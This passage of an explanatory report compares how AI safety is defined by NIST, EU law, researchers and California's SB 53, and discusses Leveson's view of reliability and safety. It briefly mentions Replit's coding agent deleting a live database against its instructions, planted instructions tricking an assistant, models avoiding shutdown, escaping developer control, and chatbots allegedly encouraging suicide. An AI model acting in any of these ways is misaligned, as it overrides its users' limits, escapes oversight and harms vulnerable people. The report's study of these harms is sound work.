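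The participants did agree that safety depends on context. A robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of a person who needs assistance. The meaning also changes with the technology. For a programming language, safety may mean that programs written in it never treat one type of data as another, while for an autonomous aircraft it may mean avoiding collisions.

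The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups risks by their source. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* summarises the three categories as malicious use, in which someone intends harm; malfunctions, in which a system fails or operates outside its intended limits; and systemic risks, which result from widespread use. Reliability is one topic within malfunctions. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, malfunctions also include loss of control, and systemic risks include effects on jobs and human autonomy.

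The same overdose could belong to any of the three categories. If the assistant misreads the dose table, the overdose is a malfunction. If a patient tricks the assistant into prescribing extra sedatives, the overdose is malicious use. If doctors across the country have relied on such assistants for so long that they no longer notice a wrong dose, part of the cause is systemic, and testing one assistant would not reveal that part.

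The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a research agenda by Casper and Mindermann, is subtitled "International Scientific Priorities for Building a Trustworthy, Reliable and Secure AI Ecosystem". It describes AI safety research as work on making AI "more trustworthy rather than merely more powerful". This nearly reverses NIST's arrangement, in which safety is one part of trustworthiness. The agenda covers four areas: assessing risks, developing systems, controlling them once they are in use, and preparing society for failures. Its glossary defines 16 terms, but not "safety", "trustworthy", "reliable" or "secure".

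The sources also cover different kinds of AI system. Casper and Mindermann cover only general-purpose AI and exclude narrow systems such as self-driving cars. The NSF programme behind the 2025 workshop began with autonomous systems, where safe operation is most obviously critical, and the workshop extended the discussion to chatbots.

### Where each document puts the seven properties

In the table, "inside" means a document places the property within safety, or within a phrase or programme with "safety" in its name. "Beside" means the document places it elsewhere. A dash means the property has no clear place of its own in the document's main headings.

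| Document | Accuracy | Reliability | Robustness | Resilience | Security | Privacy | Protection from harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIST | beside, in "valid and reliable" | beside, in "valid and reliable" | beside, in "valid and reliable" | beside, with security | beside, with resilience | beside | the meaning of "safe", for life, health, property and the environment |
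| AI Act | beside | –, but a duty to perform "consistently" | beside | beside, in robustness and cybersecurity | beside | beside, as a fundamental right | in risk management |
| EU expert group | inside | inside | inside | inside | inside | beside | inside |
| OECD | – | – | inside | – | inside | beside | inside |
| UNESCO | – | – | – | – | inside | beside | inside, and in a "do no harm" principle |
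| *Science of Safe AI* | beside | inside, for healthcare | inside | inside | inside | inside, for healthcare | inside |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | inside, in malfunctions | inside, in malfunctions | inside, in the glossary | inside, for society | inside, in malicious use | – | inside |
| Casper and Mindermann | – | inside | – | inside, for society | inside | – | inside |

Security is part of safety in every document except the two that list the properties separately. Privacy usually is not, even in the documents that use safety as a broad heading. The documents differ most on accuracy. The EU expert group includes it in safety, but the NSF workshop contrasted the two and complained that designers of learning algorithms had traditionally put accuracy first.

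Two older surveys counted how often such terms appear in guidelines. *The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) examined 84 documents and found privacy in 47 and "non-maleficence", the principle of doing no harm, in 60. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld and colleagues, 2020) examined 36 documents and found a theme of "safety and security" in 81% and privacy in 97%. Both surveys grouped safety with security, so neither survey's figures show how many documents mention safety alone. Both also predate most of the documents in the table.

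### What each arrangement is good for

Separate properties are easier to test. The health service can measure what share of doses the assistant gets right, how much that share drops when patients reword their requests, and how often a planted instruction succeeds, but there is no comparable test for whether the assistant is "safe".

However, listing a property separately does not fully define it. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a system's robustness depends on which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances it should withstand and where the system will operate, so a tester has to specify all three. For example, an assistant might handle 81% of reworded messages correctly but only 60% of voice messages from a noisy street, and neither figure measures its robustness in general. The paper adds that Europe's planned standards are too broad to supply this detail. StandICT.eu's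 *AI trustworthiness framework* describes the accuracy standard as "not specific to any particular sector", which fits that criticism.

A list also lets an organisation assign each property to someone who understands it. The clinic's pharmacist can check doses while a security engineer tries to trick the assistant. The European Commission divided the work this way when it requested standards in ten areas. These include accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but none is called safety.

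A single safety score can conceal a serious weakness. A buyer might score two assistants out of 100 for accuracy, robustness, resilience and security, then average the results. If the first gets 84 for everything, and the second gets 99 for everything except security, where it gets 39, both average 84, but the second would be much easier to attack. NIST considers trustworthiness only as strong as its weakest characteristic, which would make the scores 84 and 39.

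Harm can occur in the gaps between the properties on a list. Suppose the clinic's security team makes the assistant lock an account after three strange messages. The resilience team counts locked requests as safely stored, and the accuracy team tests only answered requests. A woman who has run out of insulin becomes confused, sends three garbled messages and gets no reply all weekend. Every team has met its target, but nobody was responsible for checking whether patients got their medicine.

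Small shortfalls also add up. If an assistant meets each of six requirements in 98% of renewals, and the failures are independent, it meets all six in only about 89% of renewals (0.98 to the sixth power). Someone who reads six reports that each give 98% could easily miss that about one renewal in nine has a fault. Most of those faults may be harmless, but the reader can't tell from the six percentages which ones are not.

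NIST acknowledges that addressing the characteristics individually will not ensure a trustworthy system. The characteristics also overlap. NIST asks that a robust system minimise harm to people in unexpected settings, which is also part of safety, and it treats resilience as part of security. A tester who finds that the assistant gives dangerous advice to foreign tourists could file the result under "robust", "safe", or both.

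A broad definition of safety starts from the harm, so it gives people a reason to look for problems that fall between the properties on a list. A patient who takes a double dose is equally ill whether a typing error or a planted instruction caused it. The OECD's test, whether a system poses an unreasonable safety risk even under misuse or adverse conditions, applies to both causes. The *International AI Safety Report* also includes harms that can arise when every system works as intended, such as the loss of jobs, which a list of technical properties would not lead a tester to examine.

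The broad definition is much less helpful after something has gone wrong. Suppose the clinic's log shows 12 "safety failures" in June, all from a faulty dose table that engineers then corrected, and 12 in July, all from a new trick with planted instructions. A manager who sees only the totals might conclude that nothing has changed, when in fact the repair worked and the clinic now needs a different specialist. *Science of Safe AI* makes a related point about design, that safety may consist of several goals that conflict or that nobody can rank on a single scale.

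How much this vagueness matters depends on what a document is for. It does little harm in a research agenda like the Singapore Consensus, because nobody has to prove compliance and a broad title may attract people from several fields. Laws need more precise terms, as the EU found with "safety component". People who buy, sell or inspect AI systems are better served by a list of separate tests plus one person who is responsible for harm, whatever its technical cause. The AI Act comes close to this by combining Article 15 with a duty to manage risk, but the combination works only if the risk managers look beyond the results of the three technical tests.

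### The rules in late 2026

NIST was revising its framework in mid-2026, so the seven characteristics may change, as they have before. The 2021 draft defined a model as reliable if small changes in its input did not alter its output, which is closer to what NIST now calls robustness.

EU law sets separate duties for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, but the standards that would explain how to meet them are late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. These standards matter because a provider that follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal gains a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities must presume that its system meets the corresponding legal requirements unless they can show otherwise.

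Several drafts went to enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote, in May 2026. They included the drafts on risk management, on logging in CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and on cybersecurity in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282*. To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided that a draft with a positive result can skip the usual final vote. Comments on such a draft can be addressed only in the next version of the standard, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025).

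Accuracy and robustness are further behind, and a change of numbering makes them hard to follow. An older data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité put logging, transparency and human oversight in Part 1 of standard 18229, and accuracy and robustness in Part 2. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) listed three parts, on logging, transparency and human oversight. Accuracy and robustness now have a document each. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start date for both Part 4, on accuracy, and Part 5, on robustness.

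The old labels are still in use. A DIN page is titled "Accuracy and robustness" but describes the transparency standard, and the risk management draft refers to Part 1 by its former name. It is therefore worth checking the date when a supplier is said to follow "18229-2".

The first harmonised standard under the Act covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its work, rather than any of the three properties. It has applied since 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The European Parliament's timeline lists the other standards as still under development that month.

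The EU has postponed the duties themselves, partly because of these delays. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the amending regulation of 8 July 2026 took effect on 27 July. The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by purpose, such as hiring programs, and from 2 August 2028 to AI inside regulated products such as lifts.

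## Which harms count as safety problems

Defining safety as freedom from unacceptable risk of harm leaves open which harms count. Suppose a bank's AI program rejects loan applications from women who would have repaid. The program causes no injury, property damage or pollution, so on the traditional engineering view it is unfair but not unsafe. Some philosophers would call it a safety problem simply because it harms people. Some researchers who fear that AI could kill everyone would agree that the bank is in the wrong but would prefer not to call this a safety problem.

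### Health, property and the environment

Safety science, which developed in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, traditionally counts harm to human health, property and the environment. Fearnley and Habli explain that harm to health usually means death, injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma. Engineers also study milder mental strain, but mainly because it causes accidents. For example, a pilot reading a cluttered cockpit display may react too late.

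*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns and colleagues, 2025), a draft paper on defining harm, gives several reasons for the focus on physical harm. Nearly everyone agrees that physical injury is bad, so a regulator can try to prevent it without taking a political side. Injuries and broken equipment are also easier to count than damage to trust or democracy. Older machines could do only a few kinds of harm. For example, a cooling pump can fail and flood a building, but it can't discriminate against people or flatter them.

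Engineers began the list with harm to people and property, and expanded it to give more weight to the environment as concern about the climate increased. The case for the list is therefore practical. It covers the harms engineers know how to assess, and they can add others once they learn to assess them.

### Every harm from AI

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose a much wider definition. A research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". Because this defines a field of research, it does not establish when a particular system is safe enough to use. Under this definition, AI safety research includes work on the bank's program, as well as work on misinformation, privacy violations and extinction.

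They expect that many researchers would accept this definition if asked, but find that the same researchers often treat bias or misinformation as marginal. So instead of asking how people use the term, they ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, and set two tests for it:

- It should explain what the field's typical research projects have in common.
- It should help to reduce the harm that AI causes.

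They compare their definition with two narrower ones. The "Catastrophic Conception" limits the field wholly or mainly to catastrophes from future AI. The "Engineering Conception" limits the field's methods rather than the harms it covers, and counts a project only if it uses the techniques of safety engineering, such as listing hazards and estimating their likelihood.

On the first test, Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that the field includes both philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power and technical work on detecting unusual inputs. These projects share little except the aim of preventing harm. The Catastrophic Conception fits the field badly because most technical research uses existing models and applies to small harms as well as large ones. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text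 contained such material. The Engineering Conception would exclude both the philosophical work on power-seeking and proposals to license models according to the computing power used to train them.

The second test compares three imaginary research communities. All three choose projects and expert advisers by how much harm they are likely to prevent. The first has no other restriction, the second considers only future catastrophes, and the third considers only engineering. The second and third will miss some useful projects. In the catastrophe-centred community, researchers who experiment on today's models must also argue that their results will apply to future ones. In practice, the people who make that argument already worry about catastrophe. Companies could also talk about distant disasters while resisting rules for their present products.

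Work on preventing catastrophes might then get less attention, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that it would lose only its automatic priority. It would still come first if it prevented the most harm, though they suspect that it does not.

Their argument on the second test is weaker than it looks, because they describe the broad community as one that already chooses well. Suppose an institute has £10 million, and each million prevents five units of harm if spent on catastrophes but only one if spent on bias. An institute with a broad remit that splits the money evenly prevents 30 units. One that funds only catastrophe work prevents 50, the same as a broad institute that chose perfectly. If the two figures were reversed, the even split would still prevent 30 units, but the catastrophe institute would prevent only 10. A broad remit protects against having picked the wrong harm, but an institute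 that chooses badly may spread its money too thinly.

Even with this definition, Harding and Kirk-Giannini exclude questions about who may legitimately hold power, justice for people whom AI has already harmed, openness valued for its own sake, and the use of AI to help people flourish. In the bank's case, changing the program to stop it rejecting good borrowers is safety work. Compensating the women is a matter of justice, and explaining the decision to them may be something the bank owes them even if it prevents no further harm. Whether a bank should have so much power over who can buy a house is a question of legitimacy. A single project can serve several of these aims and so belong to more than one field.

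### Catastrophe only, or catastrophe first

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite two versions of the catastrophe-centred view. In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues described the AI safety problem as the possibility that advanced AI would threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. Hendrycks and colleagues had defined the field more loosely in 2021, as research to make machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term risks and rare, extreme ones.

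Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has warned about AI for more than a decade, makes the best argument for keeping catastrophe separate from other harms. He says that stopping AI from killing everyone and getting banks to lend fairly need different names, because "it is usually wiser to think about different problems differently" (quoted in Albergotti, 2024, *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*).

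The two problems call for different methods. A regulator who suspects unfair lending can compare thousands of past decisions with repayment records, order the bank to correct its program and make it compensate the people it rejected. Human extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so researchers have to work from indirect evidence, such as tests of whether a model can help to build a weapon or tries to avoid being shut down. A safety office staffed by experts in lending law might have nobody who could run those tests.

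Albergotti, a technology journalist, adds an argument about institutions. He asks readers to imagine that the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which protects workers from physical harm, also had to prevent discrimination, retrain workers who had lost their jobs and cut carbon emissions. He also fears that if "AI safety" includes the ethnic mix of the people in AI-generated pictures, voters who dislike that work may turn against efforts to stop bioweapons too.

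Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, disputes the history behind this view. She told Albergotti that AI safety had a broad meaning from the start, both among academics and in tech companies' trust and safety teams, and that others were now trying to narrow it. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) argues that talk of risk to all humanity can hide the question "safety for whom?" It cites a speech by Kamala Harris, then US vice president, who asked whether it is not "existential" for a woman when an abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes.

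Yudkowsky's argument supports having two names, but it does not show which problem should be called "safety". People could just as well speak of "extinction risk" and "lending bias", and use "safety" for both. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which has long focused on existential risks from AI, similarly told Albergotti that people worried about deepfakes should talk about deepfakes.

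### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli explain the widening of "safety" with a theory from psychology. In 2016 Nick Haslam called the gradual expansion of words connected with harm "concept creep". In the 1970s, for example, "bullying" meant deliberate, repeated aggression by children against weaker children. The word then spread horizontally to new kinds of behaviour, such as abuse online and among adults at work, and vertically to milder behaviour, such as a single unkind act or an unintended one.

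Fearnley and Habli start from the engineers' list of harms and find both movements in AI safety. Horizontally, the term now covers existential risk and systemic injustice, such as biased hiring or the erosion of democracy. Britain's AI Safety Institute, for instance, named systemic discrimination and influence on democracy among its concerns. Vertically, the term now covers anxiety, low mood and dependence on chatbots, as well as trauma. They attribute much of this expansion to the technology, because a chatbot can adapt what it writes to each of its millions of users. Researchers worry particularly about children and other vulnerable people.

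Existential risk fits this account only partly. Extinction would kill people, and engineers have always counted death as a harm, so only the scale is new. A better example of horizontal creep is the loss of human control over the future, which could happen without anyone dying. Which harms count as additions also depends on where the history starts. Albergotti writes that for most of the past decade, "AI safety" was a term used by a small group of people who feared catastrophe. In his history bias was added later, while Nelson's includes it from the beginning.

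Fearnley and Habli describe two benefits of the wider meaning. People who assess risks consider more risks and how they interact. Developers also have to say which harms they mean, because "safe" no longer obviously refers to physical injury. In a safety case, they have to state whether their argument covers depression or misinformation, and for whom.

The lack of an agreed definition of safety leads to quarrels between factions and an overloaded discipline. After the first international AI Safety Summit, in 2023, the Oxford philosopher John Tasioulas complained that its declaration had stretched safety to "pretty much all values under the sun". Researchers who dislike the philosophical movements associated with existential risk may also avoid the field. And a vague term makes it easier to present a gain in general ability as a gain in safety, a practice called "safetywashing". A company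 might advertise its model's higher score on a medical exam as a safety improvement, even though the model is just as likely as before to help someone commit a poisoning.

Fearnley and Habli do not say whether the drawbacks outweigh the benefits. They ask researchers and policymakers to state which definition they use. This would reduce the confusion but would not stop the factions from competing for money.

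### Psychological harm to chatbot users

Lawsuits have made it difficult to leave psychological harm out of AI safety. In June 2026 a Canadian mother sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged her daughter's suicide. The Straits Times' *Mother sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT encouraged daughter's suicide* (2026) describes the suit as the latest of several that accuse the company of failing to deal with dangerous conversations. In October the campaigning law group Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more cases, one over the death of a 15-year-old.

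Eight US state attorneys general sued OpenAI in the same month. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims that its products were safe. Most of the harms they allege are physical or could lead to physical harm, such as encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice, and support for delusions. But the states also complain of poor tax advice and damage to critical thinking. Florida had brought a similar case in June, so nine state courts may have to consider what a company promises when it calls a chatbot safe. The courts still have to test all of these allegations.

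Even the engineers' traditional list of harms covers suicide, since it includes death. The alleged cause, a conversation, is unusual. Harm short of death is harder to classify. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit by a man with bipolar disorder, who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to try to take his own life. On the traditional view, severe delusions would probably count as harm, but increased loneliness and poor sleep alone probably would not.

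*Risk of What?*, by Fearnley and colleagues, defines psychological harm as emotional or mental suffering or distress, which covers passing frustration as well as mental illness. They chose a low threshold because a stricter one, such as a medical diagnosis, would miss much of what users experience. But a system that causes some distress can still be safe if the risk is acceptable. Suppose a chatbot briefly frustrates 100,000 of its million users in one month and makes five suicidal. Both effects are harms, but the company could reasonably accept the frustration and treat the five cases as urgent.

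They support the proposal with the example of social media, where evidence of depression, addiction and eating disorders led governments to change the rules. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological". AI systems can also harm people who never use them. One study of Dora, an automated assistant that telephones patients of Britain's National Health Service, warned that if it took all the easy cases, clinicians would see only the hard ones and might burn out sooner.

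Engineers could adapt existing methods, like the bow-tie diagram, to these harms. They put an unwanted event, such as an abusive reply from a chatbot, in the middle of the diagram, with its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Then they add measures that would block each path. More testing with hostile prompts might prevent the reply, while a limit on how long people can use the chatbot might reduce the damage afterwards.

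Fearnley and colleagues would not count systemic harms as safety problems. These harms develop over years and depend on politics, culture and the economy, so testers cannot find them by examining a model's outputs. The paper assigns them to "ethical AI", a broader category that includes safe AI. Under this classification, the bank's program would be unethical but not necessarily unsafe.

This boundary is less firm than it appears, because injustice causes distress. Fearnley and colleagues themselves mention false accusations of debt and wrongful arrests as likely sources of psychological harm, and a woman who loses a house because of the bank's program would surely suffer. If engineers assessed only each person's distress and left the wider injustice to others, as Fearnley and colleagues could suggest in reply, a discriminatory program might count as safe as long as its victims never found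 out about the discrimination.

### What researchers study and what people report

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed 383 AI safety papers, selected from nearly 2,800 candidates found up to November 2023, and grouped them by source of risk. The largest of the eight groups dealt with noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour by AI systems and included the few papers that directly discussed existential risk. They conclude that AI safety continues ordinary engineering safety and is much broader than its association with extinction suggests.

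Their search method partly explains the result. They looked for words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and in machine learning, "robust" often describes a method that copes with noisy data. Their search would have missed a paper on unfair lending that used none of these words. They acknowledge that they also concentrated on peer-reviewed work and left out the online forums where much of the discussion of catastrophe takes place. Their groups describe causes rather than harms, so the same group could cover different harms. Better handling of noisy data, for example, might prevent a car crash or an unjust refusal of a loan. The review is good evidence that published AI safety research is not mainly about extinction, but it does not show which harms that research would prevent.

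Incident records give more direct evidence of harm. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm involving AI, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *How is AI harming us?* covers 1,600 of them, classified by a language model. It found that the share involving fraud, scams and targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share due to a lack of capability or robustness fell. Systems that generate video, voices or images now account for about half of the reports. Only one incident scored above "negligible" for direct environmental damage, according to the project's *AI Incident Tracker* page.

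These records fit none of the three views neatly. A pensioner who sends her savings to a caller using a clone of her son's voice has suffered no physical injury, and engineers could dispute whether stolen money counts as "damage to property". Her loss is not a catastrophe for humanity either. Only the broad definition clearly covers it.

However, the counts are a poor measure of how common each harm is. Most incidents of harm from AI go unreported, according to slides from the MIT project on NIST's website. A fake video of a politician may reach the news within hours, while a bank's program could reject thousands of women before anyone compared the decisions. Pollution from the power stations that supply data centres builds up without any single incident to report. The AI Incident Database (2026) classed only five of the 148 incidents it added from May to July as economic harms, such as unfair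 pricing and job losses, but these harms rarely have a date or an identifiable victim. Records of past incidents also cannot include a catastrophe that has never happened.

### A number in California's law

Lawmakers have to decide which harms count, because companies need to know what they must report. California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, is the first US law on the safety of frontier AI (the most advanced models), according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). It requires developers to publish safety frameworks and share their assessments of catastrophic risk.

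*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The harm must come from a single incident and involve one of a few kinds of model behavior. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists these as giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human involvement, and escaping the control of the developer or user.

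Under this definition, a cyberattack that seriously injured 51 hospital patients could be a catastrophe, but one that injured 50 could not, unless it also cost more than $1 billion. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 separate conversations, the deaths would probably fall outside the definition because they did not come from one incident. So would 10,000 separate scams that cost their victims $200,000 each, although the losses would total $2 billion.

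No experiment could show that 50 is the correct threshold. An earlier version of the bill set it at 100, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. A lower threshold covers more disasters but gives companies more to assess. The single-incident rule focuses the law on sudden disasters but excludes harms that build up one person at a time. By excluding those harms, California has not declared them acceptable, since other laws can deal with them. Montana's case against OpenAI, for example, relies partly on state privacy law.

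### Words and priorities

Replacing the word "safety" with the names of particular harms shows how much of the dispute is about words. A person who fears extinction and a person who audits banks could agree that AI should not kill everyone and that lenders should not reject women unfairly. If they still argue about whether unfair lending is a "safety" problem, they are arguing about words. An argument about which problem should get a £10 million grant is about priorities, and defining "safety" would not settle it.

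The word "safety" can still affect what gets funded. A government that sets up an AI safety institute has to decide whom to hire, and applicants will use the institute's name to argue for their own field. This is why Harding and Kirk-Giannini care about the definition, and probably why their opponents do too.

One kind of evidence that could help set priorities is whether methods developed for everyday harms also work against catastrophic ones. Researchers could use the same method to filter hateful and dangerous material out of a model's training text, then measure how often the model produces hate speech and gives useful help with weapons. An 80% drop in both would support a single research community, while an 80% drop in hate speech and a 5% drop in help with weapons would strengthen Yudkowsky's case for separate fields.

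Better data on psychological harm would also help. Lawsuits reveal individual cases, but they do not show how often chatbots make people ill, or how often they help people who would otherwise have got worse. Casper and Mindermann recommend testing mental-health effects through a cautious, gradual release, as for a new medicine. Researchers could then compare users with similar people who had not yet received the chatbot.

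The likelihood of catastrophe is much harder to measure. If experts' guesses about the chance of an AI-assisted epidemic differ a thousandfold, their estimates of how many lives £10 million would save by helping to prevent one may differ as much. Nobody could then be sure whether the money would do more good spent on chatbot safeguards. Tests of dangerous abilities and studies of near misses can narrow that range, but probably not enough to settle every choice of this kind. Measurement also can't establish how many unfair loan refusals are as bad as one death.

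## Whether an accurate, reliable and robust system is a safe one

Most tests of AI systems measure performance. Testers check how often a system gives the right answer, whether it gives the same answer when asked again, and whether it can handle a reworded question. If good results on these tests made a system safe, separate safety tests would be unnecessary.

Nancy Leveson, an American engineer who has worked on software and safety for about four decades, argues that dependable performance does not make a system safe, although engineers have often assumed that it does. In her view, a system can do exactly what its designers specified and still cause harm, or it can fail often and harm nobody.

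### The case for dependable performance

The assumption comes from machines whose accidents usually happened because a part broke. According to an article in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, engineers blamed accidents on component failures and concluded that highly reliable components would make a system acceptably safe. They added spare parts, monitoring and fail-safe designs, and trained staff to follow procedures. If a relief valve sticks once in every 1,000 times a plant needs it, adding a second, equally reliable valve that fails independently cuts the chance that neither opens to one in a million.

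Fixing an AI system's errors often makes it safer. The clinic's assistant endangers patients when it gets a dose wrong, and making it more accurate reduces that danger. NIST warns that AI systems increase risk if they are inaccurate, unreliable or poor at handling settings beyond their training. Some researchers hardly separate safety from robustness. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) treat "Safety and Robustness" as a single dimension of trustworthiness in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a review of research on AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as web browsers and databases.

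The argument that reliability produces safety is strongest when a system's requirements cover everything that matters. If the clinic's requirements rule out every unacceptable harm, and the assistant always meets them, it never causes unacceptable harm. Anyone who rejects the argument has to explain why real requirements don't rule out every such harm.

### Harm without failure

Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed. As expected, its landing legs produced a false signal when they unfolded during the descent. The software was programmed to treat such a signal as a sign that the craft had landed, so it shut down the engines too early. The legs and the software both met their requirements, so by Leveson's definition neither failed. The designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

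Leveson calls this a component interaction accident and argues that such accidents are becoming more common as systems become too complex for designers to foresee every interaction. A spare copy of the software would not have saved the lander, because it would have followed the same instructions.

Something similar could happen at the clinic. Suppose the assistant writes "two tablets a day" because the usual tablets contain 5 mg. When these run out, the pharmacy's stock program substitutes 10 mg tablets, as its owner intended, because they contain the same medicine. Both programs work as specified, but the patient takes a double dose. Testing either program alone, however thoroughly, would not reveal the problem.

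Sensible decisions by different people can also combine to cause a disaster. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* left Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and capsized, killing 193 people. The crew member who should have closed the doors was asleep, but a sister ship had once crossed safely with its doors open. The *Herald* was also in shallow water and had an open car deck with no barriers to stop water from spreading. The people responsible for the ship's design, the harbour and the timetable had each made reasonable decisions based on the information they had, without knowing how those decisions affected one another.

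The surroundings can make a reliable device dangerous too. In a 2020 column for Communications of the ACM, Leveson compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded shopping centre. The gun is equally reliable in both places. Leveson also mentions guidance software that worked safely in the Ariane 4 rocket but led to an explosion when engineers reused it in the Ariane 5.

### Failure without harm

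A system with unreliable parts can be safe if its designers ensure that failures don't endanger anyone. A train whose brakes come on whenever it loses power may strand its passengers every week without injuring any of them. Leveson also points to operators who prevented an accident by ignoring their instructions. They were unreliable, because they did not do what their job required, but they were safe. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, by contrast, operators contributed to the accident by following the instructions from their training.

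Making a system more reliable can even make it less safe. A stronger pressure tank bursts less often, but the pressure may be higher when it does burst. If a new tank bursts a tenth as often and each burst kills 20 times as many people, the expected number of deaths doubles. Designers also have to choose whether a system shuts down at the first sign of trouble, which protects people but interrupts the work, or continues at some risk.

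Leveson summarises the argument: "High reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." The two can still be correlated. Seat belts are neither necessary nor sufficient for surviving a crash, but people who wear them survive more often. In *Relationship of reliability and safety*, a 2018 exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Sherwood (2018) quotes Leveson's sentence to defend the claim that Leveson's university and others had debunked any correlation between component reliability and system safety. Peter Ladkin, another member of the list, had rightly objected that this claim was somewhat misleading.

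In a 2020 column, Leveson makes the stronger claim that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements. Leveson had seen hundreds of such accidents, and in none of them had programmers wrongly implemented requirements that were correct, complete and safe. This is striking evidence, but its strength depends partly on the word "complete", because after almost any accident an investigator can name a requirement that would have prevented it and so conclude that the requirements were incomplete.

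The claim also fits language models less well than ordinary software. Programmers write ordinary software line by line, but a language model learns from examples and may disobey a clear instruction. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites Replit's AI coding assistant, which deleted a live database although its instructions forbade this. The requirement was safe, but the assistant failed to meet it. Improving reliability may therefore prevent a larger share of accidents with AI agents than in the cases Leveson studied.

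### Whether safety is part of reliability

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Leveson measures failure against the requirements that someone specified or assumed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) uses a wider definition, under which a system also fails if its specification "did not adequately describe the system function". The lander's software did not fail under Leveson's definition, but it did under the wider one, because nobody wanted it to cut the engines in mid-air.

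Even with this wider definition, "Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing" treats reliability and safety as separate attributes of dependability, along with availability, integrity and maintainability. Reliability is "continuity of correct service", and safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. An assistant that crashes every hour is unreliable but may still be safe. This definition of safety is narrower than the ISO/IEC one because it covers only catastrophic consequences, so an assistant whose advice sometimes gave patients a mild rash could satisfy it.

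They connect the attributes by defining dependability as the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. This resembles the engineers' definition of safety as freedom from unacceptable risk, but it covers every kind of failure, including harmless ones.

Rabanser and colleagues instead treat safety as one of four dimensions of reliability, along with consistency, robustness and predictability. They took the four from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which regulate both how often equipment fails and how bad the results are. They acknowledge that their "reliability" largely overlaps with dependability, but they leave out availability and maintainability, which depend more on the servers than on the agent's behaviour.

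Rabanser and colleagues also explain why they did not use the traditional measure of reliability, the probability of failure-free operation. Nobody can list the situations that a general-purpose AI, such as an agent browsing the web for strangers, will face, and it is also unclear which results count as failures. They therefore offer their measures as a working substitute until someone can define both.

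They use "safety" to mean only that the agent's failures have limited consequences, so an agent that competently helped a thief would not necessarily score lower. They call safety a part of reliability, but they still have to measure it separately and they leave it out of their overall reliability score. Their approach therefore supports Leveson's position more than it first appears to.

### Twelve measures of reliability

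Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on tasks from two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. The 165 GAIA tasks are questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the study used the remaining 26.

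Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers minimized the models' randomness where they could, so most of the variation came from the computing hardware and similar sources. They then rewrote each task in five ways, with typos and abbreviations like those of real users. In another test they made 20% of the agent's tool calls go wrong, for example with timeouts or error messages, though the agent could often recover by trying again. They also changed data formats, such as the format of dates. After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and a language model checked the record for broken rules.

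| Dimension | Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | average of (2*p* − 1)² over all tasks, where *p* is the share of runs that succeed | still low |
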